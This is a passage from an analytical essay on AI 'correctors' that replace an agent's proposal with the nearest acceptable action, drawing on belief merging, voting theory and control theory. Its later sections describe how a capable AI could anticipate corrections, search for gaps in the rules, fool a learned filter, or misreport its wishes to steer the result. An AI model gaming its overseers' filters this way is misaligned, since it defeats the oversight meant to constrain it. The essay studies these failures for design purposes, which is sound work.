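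Merging can also ignore some of the options a party leaves open. Konieczny and Pino Pérez describe a couple buying a car. Mary wants a small, cheap car that isn't German. Peter would accept either a small, expensive German car or a big, cheap one that isn't German. Most merging rules give the same result as if Peter had mentioned only the second option, because it is closer to what Mary wants. That may be a mistake if nobody yet knows which option Peter will prefer. *Confluence* rules merge Mary's wishes with each of Peter's options separately and then pool the results, just as update pools the corrections of each reading of a vague proposal. The results can then also include a small car that is either German or expensive, but not both.

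### What the parties disagree about

Suppose four reviewers assess two corrections. All four object to the first because it lacks a backup, while each objects to a different feature of the second. In both cases, every reviewer is one change away from being satisfied, so both corrections have the distances (1, 1, 1, 1), and any function of these distances gives them the same value.

Konieczny and Pino Pérez describe an alternative that keeps the disputed features in a *conflict vector*. For features *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the first correction has the vector (*a*, *a*, *a*, *a*) and the second has (*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*). A corrector can then treat the two cases differently, but someone still has to decide which is better. The first might be easier to resolve, because one exception to the rules would satisfy everyone. But when all the reviewers object to the same feature, that may be a sign of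 a serious flaw in the correction.

### When nobody knows whom to trust

The usual merging methods give all parties equal weight, which is a reasonable default for people's preferences. But when the parties are sources of information, equal weight treats them as equally reliable, which is different from not knowing how reliable they are.

Suppose two automated checkers estimate the risk of each correction, and the corrector chooses the lowest total.

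| Correction | Checker 1 | Checker 2 | Equal weights | Checker 1 counts 1.5 times | Checker 1 counts 3 times | Checker 2 counts 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Back up and delete | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Notify and delete | 6 | 0 | 6 | 9 | 18 | 6 |

With equal weights, backing up is clearly the best correction. If the designer then learns that Checker 1 deserves 1.5 times the weight of Checker 2, backing up ties with cancelling. The designer now has more information but a less definite answer, so the earlier confidence came from assuming equal weights rather than from evidence.

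A more cautious corrector considers every pair of weights and keeps each correction that is best under at least one pair, which here means keeping all three. A majority vote among checkers doesn't determine the right correction either, because a single dissenting checker might be more reliable than all the others together. If the designer knows that one source is completely reliable but not which one, the result should fully agree with one of the sources, as disjunctive merging requires. This suits the doctors' case if the doctor with the right diagnosis probably also has the right treatment.

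### Voting rules as the nearest consensus

In voting theory, *distance rationalisation* explains a voting rule as a way of finding the nearest consensus. As Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko describe it in *Distance Rationalization of Voting Rules*, one first decides what counts as a consensus, such as all voters ranking the same candidate first. If the actual election isn't a consensus, one finds the closest election that is and elects its winner.

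Suppose three voters rank the candidates *a*, *b*, *c*, and two rank them *b*, *c*, *a*. The table shows how far the election is from a consensus on each candidate. A *Condorcet winner* is a candidate whom a majority prefers to each of the others.

| Consensus | Distance | *a* | *b* | *c* | Winner | Voting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone ranks the same candidate first | Voters who must change their ballot | 2 | 3 | 5 | *a* | Plurality |
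| Everyone ranks the same candidate first | Swaps of neighbouring candidates | 4 | 3 | 8 | *b* | Borda |
| There is a Condorcet winner | Swaps of neighbouring candidates | 0 | 1 | 4 | *a* | Dodgson |

Plurality elects the candidate with the most first places, while Borda gives points for each place on a ballot. Both rules change the voters' ballots as little as possible to reach unanimity on a winner, but they use different distances to measure the change. Borda and Dodgson use the same distance but define consensus differently.

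A similar claim holds for almost any voting rule. Elkind and colleagues cite a theorem that Campbell and Nitzan proved in 1986, which covers any voting rule and any type of consensus under which every candidate can be the sole winner. By this theorem, there is a distance under which the rule always elects the winner of the nearest consensus if and only if the rule elects the consensus winner in every election that has one.

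The proof builds the distance from the rule itself. In *Distance rationalization of social rules*, Hadjibeyli and Wilson (2016) give a version in which two different elections are at distance 1 if one has a single winner who is also among the winners of the other, and at distance 2 otherwise. For an election without a consensus, the nearest consensus elections are then those whose winners the rule already elects. This distance is a metric. *Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting* (2023) comments that a metric like this "somewhat trivializes" the idea, because it measures the difference between outcomes instead of between elections.

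Elkind and colleagues respond by restricting the distances. They start with a distance between two ballots and combine it across voters, for example by taking the sum or the maximum. Many familiar rules fit this pattern. Single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes, doesn't fit it for any of the four standard types of consensus, provided that the distance treats all candidates alike and the combining function is reasonable. With this restriction, the claim that a rule finds the nearest consensus is informative, because it is false for some rules.

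A similar construction works for correctors. Take any corrector that returns a single action and leaves acceptable proposals alone, and suppose the acceptable set stays fixed. Let the distance between two different actions be 1 if the corrector turns one into the other, and 2 otherwise. This is a metric, and every correction is the nearest acceptable action under it. Even a corrector that answers every forbidden plan by notifying the owner and deleting all the records would therefore count as picking the nearest acceptable action. The claim that a corrector picks the nearest action is more informative when the rules vary, because the same distance must then fit the corrections under all of them. But the earlier theorems showed that many bad correctors can still meet that requirement.

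The fact that a correction is the closest acceptable action to the AI's proposal supports it only if there are reasons for using that distance other than the corrections it produces, such as measurements of how much is lost with each kind of change. If the designer instead fitted the distance to test cases, the support for the correction comes from the overseer's judgement of those cases.

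## When the nearest acceptable action is a bad one

A designer can choose a distance for good reasons and still get bad corrections. This can happen even if the AI isn't scheming and doesn't know that a corrector exists. A better distance solves some of the problems below. Others come from the rules, or from staying close to a proposal that isn't worth staying close to.

### Jumps between similar proposals

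Suppose a car's steering command runs from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), and an obstacle ahead rules out everything between −0.5 and 0.5. A proposal of 0.01 becomes 0.5, while one of −0.01 becomes −0.5. Either swerve may be fine on its own, but if sensor noise keeps changing the proposal's sign, the car will jerk from side to side and may hit the obstacle.

A jump like this occurs wherever two acceptable actions tie for nearest, because moving the proposal slightly toward either one makes that one the only nearest action. Avoiding jumps therefore requires every proposal to have a single nearest acceptable action. In a Euclidean space with finitely many dimensions, every point has exactly one nearest point in a non-empty set if and only if the set is closed (it includes its own edge) and convex. *Chebyshev Sets, Klee Sets, and Chebyshev Centers with respect to Bregman Distances* (2010)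 recounts that Bunt and Motzkin independently proved the harder half of this theorem in the 1930s. Markgraf and colleagues assumed convexity to rule out ties, and the theorem shows that no weaker assumption about the set would be enough.

Switching to another common distance doesn't remove the need for convexity. Assadi, Haghshenas and Hosseini Guive (2008), in *Convexity of Čebyšev Sets Through Differentiability of Distance Function*, report that unique nearest points also require convexity for any smooth norm, including all the weighted norms discussed earlier. Bauschke, Wang and colleagues (2007), in *Bregman distances and Chebyshev sets*, extend the result to a family of distances that includes KL divergence.

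Changing the distance can move the jump in the steering command but can't prevent it. A corrector that leaves acceptable commands alone returns −0.5 for −0.5 and 0.5 for 0.5. If its output changed gradually as the proposal moved from one to the other, it would have to pass through 0, which would steer the car into the obstacle. Counting changes to the left double, for example, moves the jump from 0 to about −0.17, which helps if most proposals are close to 0. The corrector could also store which way it last steered and add 0.2 to the distance for switching sides. A car already steering right would then keep doing so until the proposal fell below −0.1.

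In other cases a corrector can avoid jumps, but only by choosing actions that accomplish much less. Suppose only one of two pumps may run at a time. The nearest correction of (10.1, 10) is (10.1, 0), and that of (10, 10.1) is (0, 10.1). A corrector could instead subtract the smaller number from both, which gives (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1). These corrections are close together but pump almost no water.

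### Plans that work only as a whole

Suppose an agent plans to move customer records to a new server by copying them, directing customers to the new server, and then deleting the records from the old one. The rules forbid the copying because the new server isn't approved for personal data.

| Acceptable plan | Steps changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect customers and delete the old records | 1 | Customers reach an empty server and the records are lost |
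| Redirect customers only | 2 | Customers reach an empty server |
| Delete the old records only | 2 | The records are lost |
| Do nothing | 3 | Everything works as before |

The nearest plan is the worst, and the farthest is the best. Weighting the steps differently can't change which plan is nearest, because every acceptable plan drops the copying and the others also drop something else. Describing the plans by different features can change it, as with the false notice earlier. If the last two features are "redirects if and only if it copies" and "deletes if and only if it copies", doing nothing changes one feature and the plan in the top row changes three.

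Correcting to the nearest acceptable action can also ruin a plan made of amounts. Suppose an agent at a water-treatment plant proposes 10 units of acid and 10 units of a base that neutralises it, and a new rule limits the base to 6. The nearest acceptable action cuts the base to 6 and leaves the acid at 10. If each unit of acid does 1 unit of good, and each unit that the base doesn't neutralise does 3 units of harm, this correction is worth 10 − 12 = −2. Cancelling the plan is worth 0, and using 6 units of each chemical is worth 6. Giving the two chemicals separate weights in the distance leads to the same correction, because the rule forces only the base to change. But if *d*₁ is the change in the acid and *d*₂ the change in the base, the squared distance (*d*₁ − *d*₂)² + *d*₂² gives 6 units of each, because it penalises changing one without the other.

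In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved a general result of this kind, called the theory of the second best. The best allocation of a country's resources satisfies a list of conditions. If one of them can't be met, satisfying the rest is generally no longer best. Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, gives the example of a country that makes one good and imports two others. With no other distortions, the best tariff on each import is zero. But if the government can't remove its tariff on one import, say cars, zero is no longer best for the other. The government should subsidise the other import if people use it with cars, as they do petrol, and tax it more heavily than cars if they use it with the domestic good.

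Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, points out that the theorem is about optimisation, not just economics. The theorem has an exception for separable problems, which are roughly those whose parts don't affect each other. Lipsey knows of few demonstrated cases in real economies. But plans often have separate parts, such as the monthly sales report that the deletion rule didn't mention, and a corrector is right to leave those alone.

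The political theorist Robert Goodin imagined a buyer who wants a new silver Rolls-Royce but can't get one. The buyer may prefer a year-old black Mercedes to a new silver Ford, although the Ford differs from the ideal in one feature and the Mercedes in all three. Critics reply that colour and age are superficial. Wiens argues that even when plans are described by features that matter in themselves, the plan nearest the ideal can be worse than one further away. For example, if a society's worth is its freedom times its equality times its security, missing the ideal balance between two of them can change the best balance with the third.

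Schwarz, in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, answers that the values of truly basic goods add up. If more of each good is also always better, Schwarz finds it plausible that the best achievable state is the one closest to the ideal. This works if the distance measures each shortfall by the value lost, but then the distance is just the overseer's value function restated. It is also measured from the overseer's ideal, whereas a corrector measures from the AI's proposal.

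### Relying on the agent to finish the job

Some corrections add a step for the agent to carry out later. Philosophers have argued about a similar case, which Holly Smith introduced in 1978 and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed in 1986. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a student asks Professor Procrastinate to comment on a paper before a job talk. If Procrastinate agrees and reads it, the student will get a first-rate job. If Procrastinate declines, someone else will give mediocre comments and the student will get a second-rate job. But if Procrastinate agreed, Procrastinate would in fact never read the paper, and the student would get no job.

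*Possibilists* say Procrastinate should agree, because agreeing is part of the best thing Procrastinate can do. *Actualists* say Procrastinate should decline, because agreeing would lead to the worst result. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes an obvious objection to actualism, which is that it implies both that Procrastinate ought to say no and that Procrastinate ought to say yes and then write, and nobody can do both. Jackson and Pargetter replied that the first obligation holds only because Procrastinate wouldn't write. If Procrastinate did say yes and write, the obligation to say no would disappear.

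Suppose an agent proposes to open a firewall and install an update, and the rules require it to close the firewall afterwards. Adding "close the firewall" changes one step, while cancelling changes two, so minimal correction adds the step. If the update is worth 10, cancelling is worth 0 and leaving the firewall open costs 40, the correction is better than cancelling only if

10*p* − 40(1 − *p*) > 0,

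where *p* is the chance that the agent closes the firewall. So *p* has to be more than 80%. An agent that often loses track of its tasks may not be that reliable.

Even a possibilist could agree that the corrector should cancel if *p* is low, because possibilism concerns what someone can do, and the corrector can't carry out the agent's later step. Measuring the distance between written plans doesn't solve the problem, because it counts every step in the plan as done. Measuring the distance between predicted outcomes could solve it if the prediction included the chance that the agent forgets. It may be simpler to have a timer close the firewall, so that closing it doesn't depend on the agent.

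### Edits that nobody intended

Security researchers have studied *edit monitors*, which can let a running program's action through, hold it back or insert another. They usually require the monitor's output to comply with the policy and the monitor to leave compliant programs alone. These requirements correspond to Success and Vacuity, but they don't determine how the monitor should repair bad behaviour.

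Bielova and Massacci (2008), in *Do you really mean what you actually enforced?*, examined a simple market where customers must pay for the apples they take. An earlier paper had drawn a monitor for this market and given a general method for building monitors, which Bielova and Massacci used to build a second monitor for the same market. Both monitors let the purchase through when customers followed the rules, differing only in the order of taking and paying. Their responses differed when customers broke the rules, and often neither monitor did what one would expect.

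Suppose a customer takes one apple without paying, then pays for two more and takes them. The natural repair is to cancel the unpaid apple and let the purchase of the other two go ahead. The first monitor issued a warning and stopped there. The second produced no output, because it passes on only the longest legal beginning of a sequence, so an early mistake blocks everything after it.

Neither monitor minimises a distance, though doing so would help here. Removing the first apple takes one edit and leaves the proper purchase intact. Inserting a payment for that apple also takes one edit, but it charges the customer for something they may not have agreed to buy. The designer would still have to choose between them. The monitor would also have to act before it knew what the customer would do next, so it couldn't always find the smallest edit to the whole sequence.

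*Predictability of Enforcement* (2011) proposes a third requirement, "no surprises on bad input", modelled on continuity in calculus. It would rule out many odd repairs. But the steering example shows that a corrector can't always be strictly continuous and also leave acceptable proposals alone.

### Gentler versions of harmful plans

In 1984 the philosopher James Forrester published a puzzle about murder that became known as the deepest paradox of deontic logic, the logic of obligation. Joaquin (2023), in *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic*, sets out the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

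1. Smith ought not to murder Jones.
2. If Smith does murder Jones, Smith ought to do it gently.
3. Smith does murder Jones, so Smith ought to murder Jones gently.
4. Murdering Jones gently involves murdering Jones, and whatever an obligatory act involves is also obligatory. So Smith ought to murder Jones.

The conclusion contradicts the first premise. Joaquin reports that philosophers haven't agreed on a solution. Some reject the principle in the fourth step. *Two-Phase Deontic Logic* (van der Torre and Tan, 2000) treats the second premise as a *contrary-to-duty* obligation, which applies only when someone violates another obligation, and keeps such obligations separate from those that describe the ideal.

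A corrector can make a similar mistake by treating the proposed action as inevitable. Suppose a hospital forbids staff to send patients' records to outsiders, and also requires them to tell the patient if records are sent anyway. An agent proposes to send some records without telling the patient. If the corrector assumes the records will be sent, it will add a message to the patient and let the agent send them. But the records haven't been sent yet, so the first rule still applies and the corrector should stop the agent from sending them. The second rule is for cases where it is too late to prevent the disclosure, such as when someone sent the records yesterday.

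The rules may also not cover what is wrong with a plan. Suppose an agent proposes to email 5,000 pensioners, falsely telling them that their bank has frozen their accounts and asking for their PINs. If the only relevant rule limits bulk email to 500 recipients, the nearest acceptable action is to send the same email to 500 of them. This is less harmful than the original plan, but it is still fraud, because minimal correction preserves everything that the rules don't forbid. The overseer would rank sending nothing first, 500 emails second and 5,000 last, while ranking by distance from the proposal gives the opposite order.

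A distance that better reflected the plan's purpose would make this worse, because it would favour whichever permitted message obtained the most PINs. The solution is a rule against fraud, or a corrector that can detect a bad purpose and refuse.

### Errors at the edge of the rules

Projection puts the corrected action on the edge of the acceptable set, because if acceptable actions surrounded it, one of them would be closer to the proposal. Changing the weights can move the corrected action along the edge but not away from it. A small error in the rule also does the most damage at the edge.

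Suppose a crane's rule allows loads up to 100 kg, but the true safe limit follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 kg and a standard deviation of 2 kg. If a corrector reduces every heavier load to 100 kg, the corrected load will exceed the true limit half the time. The designer could add a margin by lowering the permitted load. The table assumes a penalty of 1 for each kilogram of margin and 200 for exceeding the true limit.

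| Margin | Chance of exceeding the true limit | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 100 |
| 2 kg | 16% | 33.7 |
| 4 kg | 2.3% | 8.6 |
| 6 kg | 0.13% | 6.3 |
| 8 kg | 0.003% | 8.0 |

The first few kilograms of margin greatly reduce the risk, but beyond about 6 kg the lost capacity outweighs the extra safety. The lower limit of 94 kg has to apply to every proposal. If the corrector used it only for loads above 100 kg, it would cut a load of 101 kg to 94 kg but leave a load of 99 kg unchanged.

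When a plan's features are yes-or-no, the nearest correction also only just meets the rules. By Hamming distance, undoing any one of its changes gives a plan that breaks the rules, since otherwise that plan would have been nearer. For example, if the correction is to back up the records before deleting them and the backup silently fails, the result is the original unsafe deletion. Requiring both a backup and a notification would provide a margin, because the plan would still meet the original rule if one of them failed.

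A margin protects only against errors of roughly the expected size, so it may not be enough if the AI searches for gaps in the rules.

### Controllers that get stuck

Safety filters correct one command at a time, and their corrections can cancel all of a controller's progress. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada, 2020) describes a simulation of a point moving toward a goal at (0, 0), with a circular obstacle of radius 1.5 centred at (0, 3). At each moment, the program computed the smallest safe command, with a penalty for too little progress. Points that started near the top of the obstacle came to rest there. One that started at (4, 4), far from the obstacle, also never reached the goal.

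A simpler filter, which corrects the commands of a separate controller, shows why this can happen. Suppose the controller weights squared sideways errors six times as heavily as squared vertical ones. At position (*x*, *y*), it proposes a sideways speed of −6*x* and a vertical speed of −*y*. At the top of the obstacle, (0, 4.5), it proposes moving straight down at a speed of 4.5. The filter forbids moving into the obstacle, so the nearest safe command is to stay still. Because the position hasn't changed, the controller proposes the same command again.

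A small push doesn't free the point. If the point moves 0.15 to the right, the controller proposes moving left at 0.9 and down at about 4.5. The obstacle's edge has a slope of about 0.1 there, which turns the downward push into a rightward one of about 0.45. The leftward push is stronger, so the point slides back to the top. If the controller weighted both directions equally, the leftward push would be only 0.15, and the point would slide to the right and around the obstacle.

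Changing how the controller measures distance from the goal can therefore keep most paths from getting stuck. But adjusting the weights the filter gives to horizontal and vertical changes can't remove every stopping point. The filtered command moves the point clockwise on the far right of the obstacle and anticlockwise on the far left. Somewhere over the top the direction has to reverse, and the point stops there, at what engineers call an *unwanted equilibrium*.

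Reis and colleagues' remedy is to rotate the controller's measure of distance from the goal as the point nears the obstacle, so that the controller never pushes the point straight into the edge. They prove that this removes all the unwanted equilibria on the edge of a convex obstacle, and in their simulations every path then reached the goal. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) finds where all the equilibria can occur for a broad class of systems and proposes a modified program. Removing equilibria doesn't guarantee that the point reaches the goal, because it can also circle forever.

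Software agents can get stuck in a similar way. Suppose an agent proposes to save a report in a shared folder, and the corrector redirects it to a private one. The agent checks the shared folder, doesn't find the report and proposes to save it there again. Each correction is small, and no distance between single actions can reveal the repetition. A corrector that logs its corrections could detect the loop and tell the agent, or a person, that the rules don't allow the task as it stands.

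## Proposers that anticipate the correction

An agent that keeps trying to save a report in a forbidden folder doesn't foresee that the corrector will redirect it. A more capable AI might work out how the corrector changes each proposal and choose its proposals accordingly. If the set of acceptable actions is correct and fixed, and there is only one proposer, this foresight gets the AI nothing it couldn't get by proposing an acceptable action directly.

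### What one proposer can reach

The proof needs only two properties of the corrector. It always returns an acceptable action (Success), and it leaves acceptable proposals alone (Vacuity).

1. Whatever the AI proposes, the action that takes effect is in *S*, so the AI can't reach anything outside *S*.
2. For any action *s* in *S*, the AI can propose *s* and the corrector will let it through, so the AI can reach everything in *S*.

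The AI can therefore reach exactly the acceptable actions. If *u*(*s*) is the worth of action *s* by the AI's own standards, the most it can achieve is

max *u*(C(*a*)) over all proposals *a* = max *u*(*s*) over all *s* in *S*.

Random tie-breaking doesn't change this, because a lottery among acceptable actions is worth no more on average than the best of them.

The AI still chooses among acceptable actions, and the distance does not limit that choice. In the power example, weights of 1 and 9 meant the hospital bore only a tenth of any cut. But an AI that favours the other building can propose (4, 1), which uses exactly 5 units, so the corrector leaves it unchanged and the hospital bears the whole cut. To protect the hospital from such an AI, a designer has to write a minimum supply into the rules.

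*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for an AI that acts many times in a row. Oh and colleagues call a filter perfect if it has the same two properties, where an action counts as safe if the system can still avoid failure forever afterwards. With a perfect filter in place, the AI's best possible performance equals that of the best safe policy. The proof assumes that the filter doesn't change over time and that the system starts in a safe state. Oh and colleagues present this as good news, because the filter reduces the AI's performance no more than safety itself requires. An overseer with different goals may find the result less welcome, since the AI can still follow the safe policy that best serves its own goals.

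Nearest-point correction helps a proposer that doesn't know the rules. An agent that wants to spend as much as possible, but doesn't know that only 40 units remain, can propose 1,000 and let the corrector cut the amount to 40. If the corrector refused excessive proposals instead, the agent would have to guess the limit.

Some AIs don't anticipate corrections. Langlois and Everitt (2021) show in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that whether an AI does so depends on its training objective, as the next section explains.

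### When the rules have gaps

Suppose 1,000 plans satisfy the rules, and one of them is harmful in a way the rule-writers overlooked. A proposer that picks a plan at random will choose the harmful one about once in a thousand times. But if the harmful plan best serves the proposer's goal, a proposer that searches for the best plan will choose it every time.

In *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described what happens when people try to close such gaps one by one. His example is an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it organises files and tells jokes. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin, so the programmers add a large penalty for that. The AI switches to cocaine. They penalise every drug on the list of prohibited substances, and it considers inventing a new one. They penalise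 drugging people by force, and it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay humans to do it, and then to run advertisements that persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. After one more penalty, the AI goes back to being helpful and the problem seems solved. But it later becomes too capable for the programmers to edit against its will, and it finds a way to alter people's brains so that they produce opiates themselves.

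Yudkowsky expects this pattern under three conditions:

- The AI searches for actions that lead to its goal, so whatever made the blocked action attractive also makes similar ones attractive.
- There are too many possible actions for anyone to check them all. In noughts and crosses, a programmer can ban the centre square and be sure that no other square is almost the same.
- The AI has no complete definition of what people value. A chess program doesn't need endless patches, because the rules define exactly what counts as winning.

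People behave this way too, for example when a new law bans a profitable practice and businesses adopt one that barely complies. An early case in software was Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that designed fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required each fleet to hold some ships back as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships as tenders so that they could swap places with damaged ships at the front. In 1982 the organisers changed the rules to slow these swaps, but the new rules opened more loopholes than they closed. One of these allowed a damaged ship to sink itself so that it wouldn't make the fleet less agile.

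In a comment on the Arbital entry, Paul Christiano agreed that maximising a goal while penalising a list of bad methods "looks totally doomed". He therefore doubted that anyone sensible would build an AI this way, and saw the problem as an argument against one kind of design. He may be right about how developers specify an AI's goals. But the structure is much the same when a corrector enforces a list of prohibitions on an AI with somewhat wrong goals, even if nobody wrote those goals down.

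Stuart Armstrong suggested that an AI might learn the pattern behind the prohibitions it is given. Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, and its owner forbids it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one, and later a red one. The robot could infer from the successive prohibitions that it shouldn't break vases, instead of following each one to the letter. Armstrong pointed out that even the first prohibition requires some generalisation, since it has to cover white vases in every room and light. He left open whether people could supply enough examples, and whether the AI might learn to manipulate them instead.

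Yudkowsky doubts that examples would be enough, because a single word like "poisonous" covers a very complicated set of molecules. This is less of an obstacle for an AI that already understands such words. A proposer that learns the pattern and adopts it as part of its goal stops looking for ways around the rule, but if only the corrector learns it, the proposer still has a reason to look for mistakes in what the corrector learned. Langlois and Everitt mention an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a learned filter.

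Arbital recommends letting the AI choose only from categories of action that people have approved, instead of allowing everything they haven't banned. For a corrector, this means building *S* from a list of approved actions. By the reachability result, the AI can then do only what is on the list. However, *S* excludes good actions that nobody has considered, and the approved categories may still contain gaps.

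### Nearest and next-best

An AI with a "nearest unblocked strategy" responds to a block by picking the action that is next-best for its goal. This action is often similar to the blocked one because similar actions tend to have similar results, but the AI isn't aiming for similarity. A corrector instead picks the acceptable action nearest to the proposal, whether or not it serves the AI's goal.

Suppose the AI proposes to inject people with heroin, and the rules forbid it to administer any drug. If the distance counts changed steps, the nearest acceptable action might be to inject them with salt water, which would make nobody happy. The AI's next-best action might be the advertising campaign, which shares hardly any steps with the injection. A corrector that chooses the replacement would produce the salt water injection, while one that blocks the plan and lets the AI try again would get the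 campaign. An AI that anticipated the correction would propose the campaign from the start.

Under every possible set of rules, the correction matches the action the AI would itself choose only if the distance ranks the alternatives exactly as the AI's goal does. This happens with Lin and Xu's weights when the AI's value function is quadratic and peaks at the proposal, so the corrector then picks the AI's next-best action. Under a particular set of rules, the two rankings only need to agree on the best acceptable action. For example, if the limit were 40, an agent that wants to spend 70 and values each unit would itself choose 40, which is also the acceptable amount nearest to 70.

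### When several parties make proposals

If a corrector merges the wishes of several parties, none of them can be sure of getting the acceptable action it asks for, and a party may gain by misreporting its wishes. Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2007), in *The Strategy-Proofness Landscape of Merging*, give the example of three friends planning a holiday, which can be long or short and can include the seaside, the mountains, both or neither.

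- Marie would accept a long holiday with both seaside and mountains, a short one in the mountains, or a short one at home.
- Alain would accept a long holiday at the seaside or a short one in the mountains.
- Pierre would accept a long holiday at the seaside or a short one at home.

The group adds up each person's Hamming distance to the nearest holiday they would accept. The table leaves out the other four holidays, which all have totals of at least 3.

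| Holiday | Marie, honest | Marie, hiding a goal | Alain | Pierre | Total if honest | Total if hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, at home | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Short, mountains | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long, seaside | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Long, seaside and mountains | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

If everyone is honest, three holidays tie, including the long one at the seaside, which Marie doesn't want. But if Marie doesn't mention that she would accept a long holiday with both, she appears to be two changes away from the seaside holiday instead of one. That holiday is then eliminated, and both remaining holidays suit her. She loses nothing by hiding the goal, because the long holiday with both wasn't going to win.

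Checking that each stated goal is genuine wouldn't expose Marie, since she would accept both holidays she lists. Everaere and colleagues prove that under distance-based merging, nobody gains by merely adding false goals to their true ones. When the distances are summed and a party cares only whether the result fits its goals, a party that can gain by lying can also gain by stating a single true goal and hiding the rest.

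### Which methods resist misreporting

A merging method is *strategy-proof* if no party can get a better result by misreporting. Everaere and colleagues compare results for a party in three ways: whether at least one winning outcome is among its goals, whether all are, and what share are. The share of winning outcomes that are among Marie's goals rises from two thirds to all.

| Method | When misreporting never pays |
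|---|---|
| 0-or-1 distance, with any way of combining distances | Always, by all three tests |
| Quota rules | Always, by all three tests |
| Hamming distance, sum | When the party has a single goal. By the first two tests, also with two parties and no constraints |
| Hamming distance, gmin | When every party has a single goal. By the first two tests, also with two parties and no constraints |
| Hamming distance, leximax | Only by the second test, with two parties, no constraints and a single goal for the party that might lie |

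Summing 0-or-1 distances works much like approval voting, in which each party approves any number of outcomes and the outcomes with the most approvals win. The results for quota rules and gmin come from *Disjunctive Merging*. The drawback of quota rules is that they may select nothing, if no acceptable outcome satisfies enough of the parties.

The result for sums holds for any distance that satisfies the triangle inequality. Suppose a party's only goal is *g*, but another outcome *w* beats it when the party is honest. Let *D* be the total distance from an outcome to the other parties' goals.

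1. Since *w* beats *g*, *d*(*w*, *g*) + *D*(*w*) < *D*(*g*).
2. Suppose *g* would be among the winners if the party claimed to want *x*. Then *d*(*g*, *x*) + *D*(*g*) ≤ *d*(*w*, *x*) + *D*(*w*).
3. Adding the two and cancelling gives *d*(*w*, *g*) + *d*(*g*, *x*) < *d*(*w*, *x*).

This would mean that going from *w* to *x* by way of *g* is shorter than going directly, which the triangle inequality rules out. So the lie can't make *g* win. A similar argument shows that the lie can't remove *g*'s rivals from a tie.

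A corrector with one proposer doesn't need the triangle inequality, but when there are several proposers, the inequality can protect against lies. Squared distance gives no such protection. If one party wants a dial at 0 and another wants it at 10, minimising the sum of squared distances sets it to 5. The first party can get the dial set to 0 by claiming to want −10.

Leximax rewards a party for pretending to be worse off. In an example adapted from *The Strategy-Proofness Landscape of Merging*, a rule requires the agent to notify the records' owner whatever else it does. The records officer wants to keep the records and the AI wants to delete them, but both want to notify the owner.

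| Acceptable plan | Officer's distance | AI's distance, honest | AI's distance, exaggerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep and notify | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Delete and notify | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If both are honest, the plans tie. But suppose the AI claims to want to delete the records without notifying anyone, which the rule forbids. The largest distance is then 2 for keeping the records and 1 for deleting them, so leximax selects deletion, and the AI gets exactly what it wanted by making an unacceptable proposal. Under the sum, both totals rise to 2 and the plans still tie. The officer could restore the tie under leximax by also exaggerating and claiming to want neither a deletion nor a notice. Everaere and colleagues observe that egalitarian methods are generally easier to manipulate than majority methods, because they are designed to keep the result close to every party, so a small change in one report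 can greatly change the result.

These guarantees also assume that an outcome outside a party's goals is worth nothing to it. If a party also values outcomes close to its goals, the guarantees fail even for the 0-or-1 distance. Suppose plans have three yes-or-no features, the AI wants the forbidden plan 000, and another party wants 110. If the AI is honest, it has no influence and 110 wins. If it asks for 001, which is acceptable, the two plans tie, and 001 is only one change away from what the AI wants. An overseer may not mind this kind of misreporting, since the AI is only taking the rules into account.

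A proposer can also exploit how ties are settled. *Manipulating Skeptical and Credulous Consequences when Merging Beliefs* (Haret and Wallner, 2019) studies groups that settle a tie feature by feature, for example by including a feature only if every winning outcome has it. In one example, four judges choose who receives an award, and the fourth wants it to go to candidate *a* alone. When the group minimizes the sum of Hamming distances, an honest report from the fourth judge leads to a tie between "*b*" and "*a* and *b*", so only *b* receives the award. If the fourth judge claims to want both *a* and *c*, those two receive it. The judge gains despite having a single goal, because the new result includes *a*.

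Haret and Wallner find that nearly all the main methods are open to this kind of manipulation. The exception is summing Hamming distances when every party reports a single outcome and there are no constraints. The method then amounts to a separate majority vote on each feature, so a party can't gain on one feature by lying about another. A corrector can't rely on this exception, because the safety rules are constraints.

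Voting theory suggests that no method will fully solve the problem. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that choose one of at least three outcomes from voters' rankings. If every outcome can win and the rule is strategy-proof, meaning nobody can ever gain by lying, one voter is a dictator who always gets their favourite. Correction with a single proposer is strategy-proof because the AI is a dictator within the acceptable set.

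Manipulation may be hard in practice, because a party has to know roughly what the others will report, and Haret and Wallner show that even deciding whether a suitable lie exists can be computationally very difficult. But Everaere and colleagues consider manipulation a more serious problem with artificial agents than with people, because the agents can compute more. They also expect methods that resist coordinated lying to be very hard to find, which is a concern if several of the parties are copies of one AI.

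### When the proposal has effects of its own

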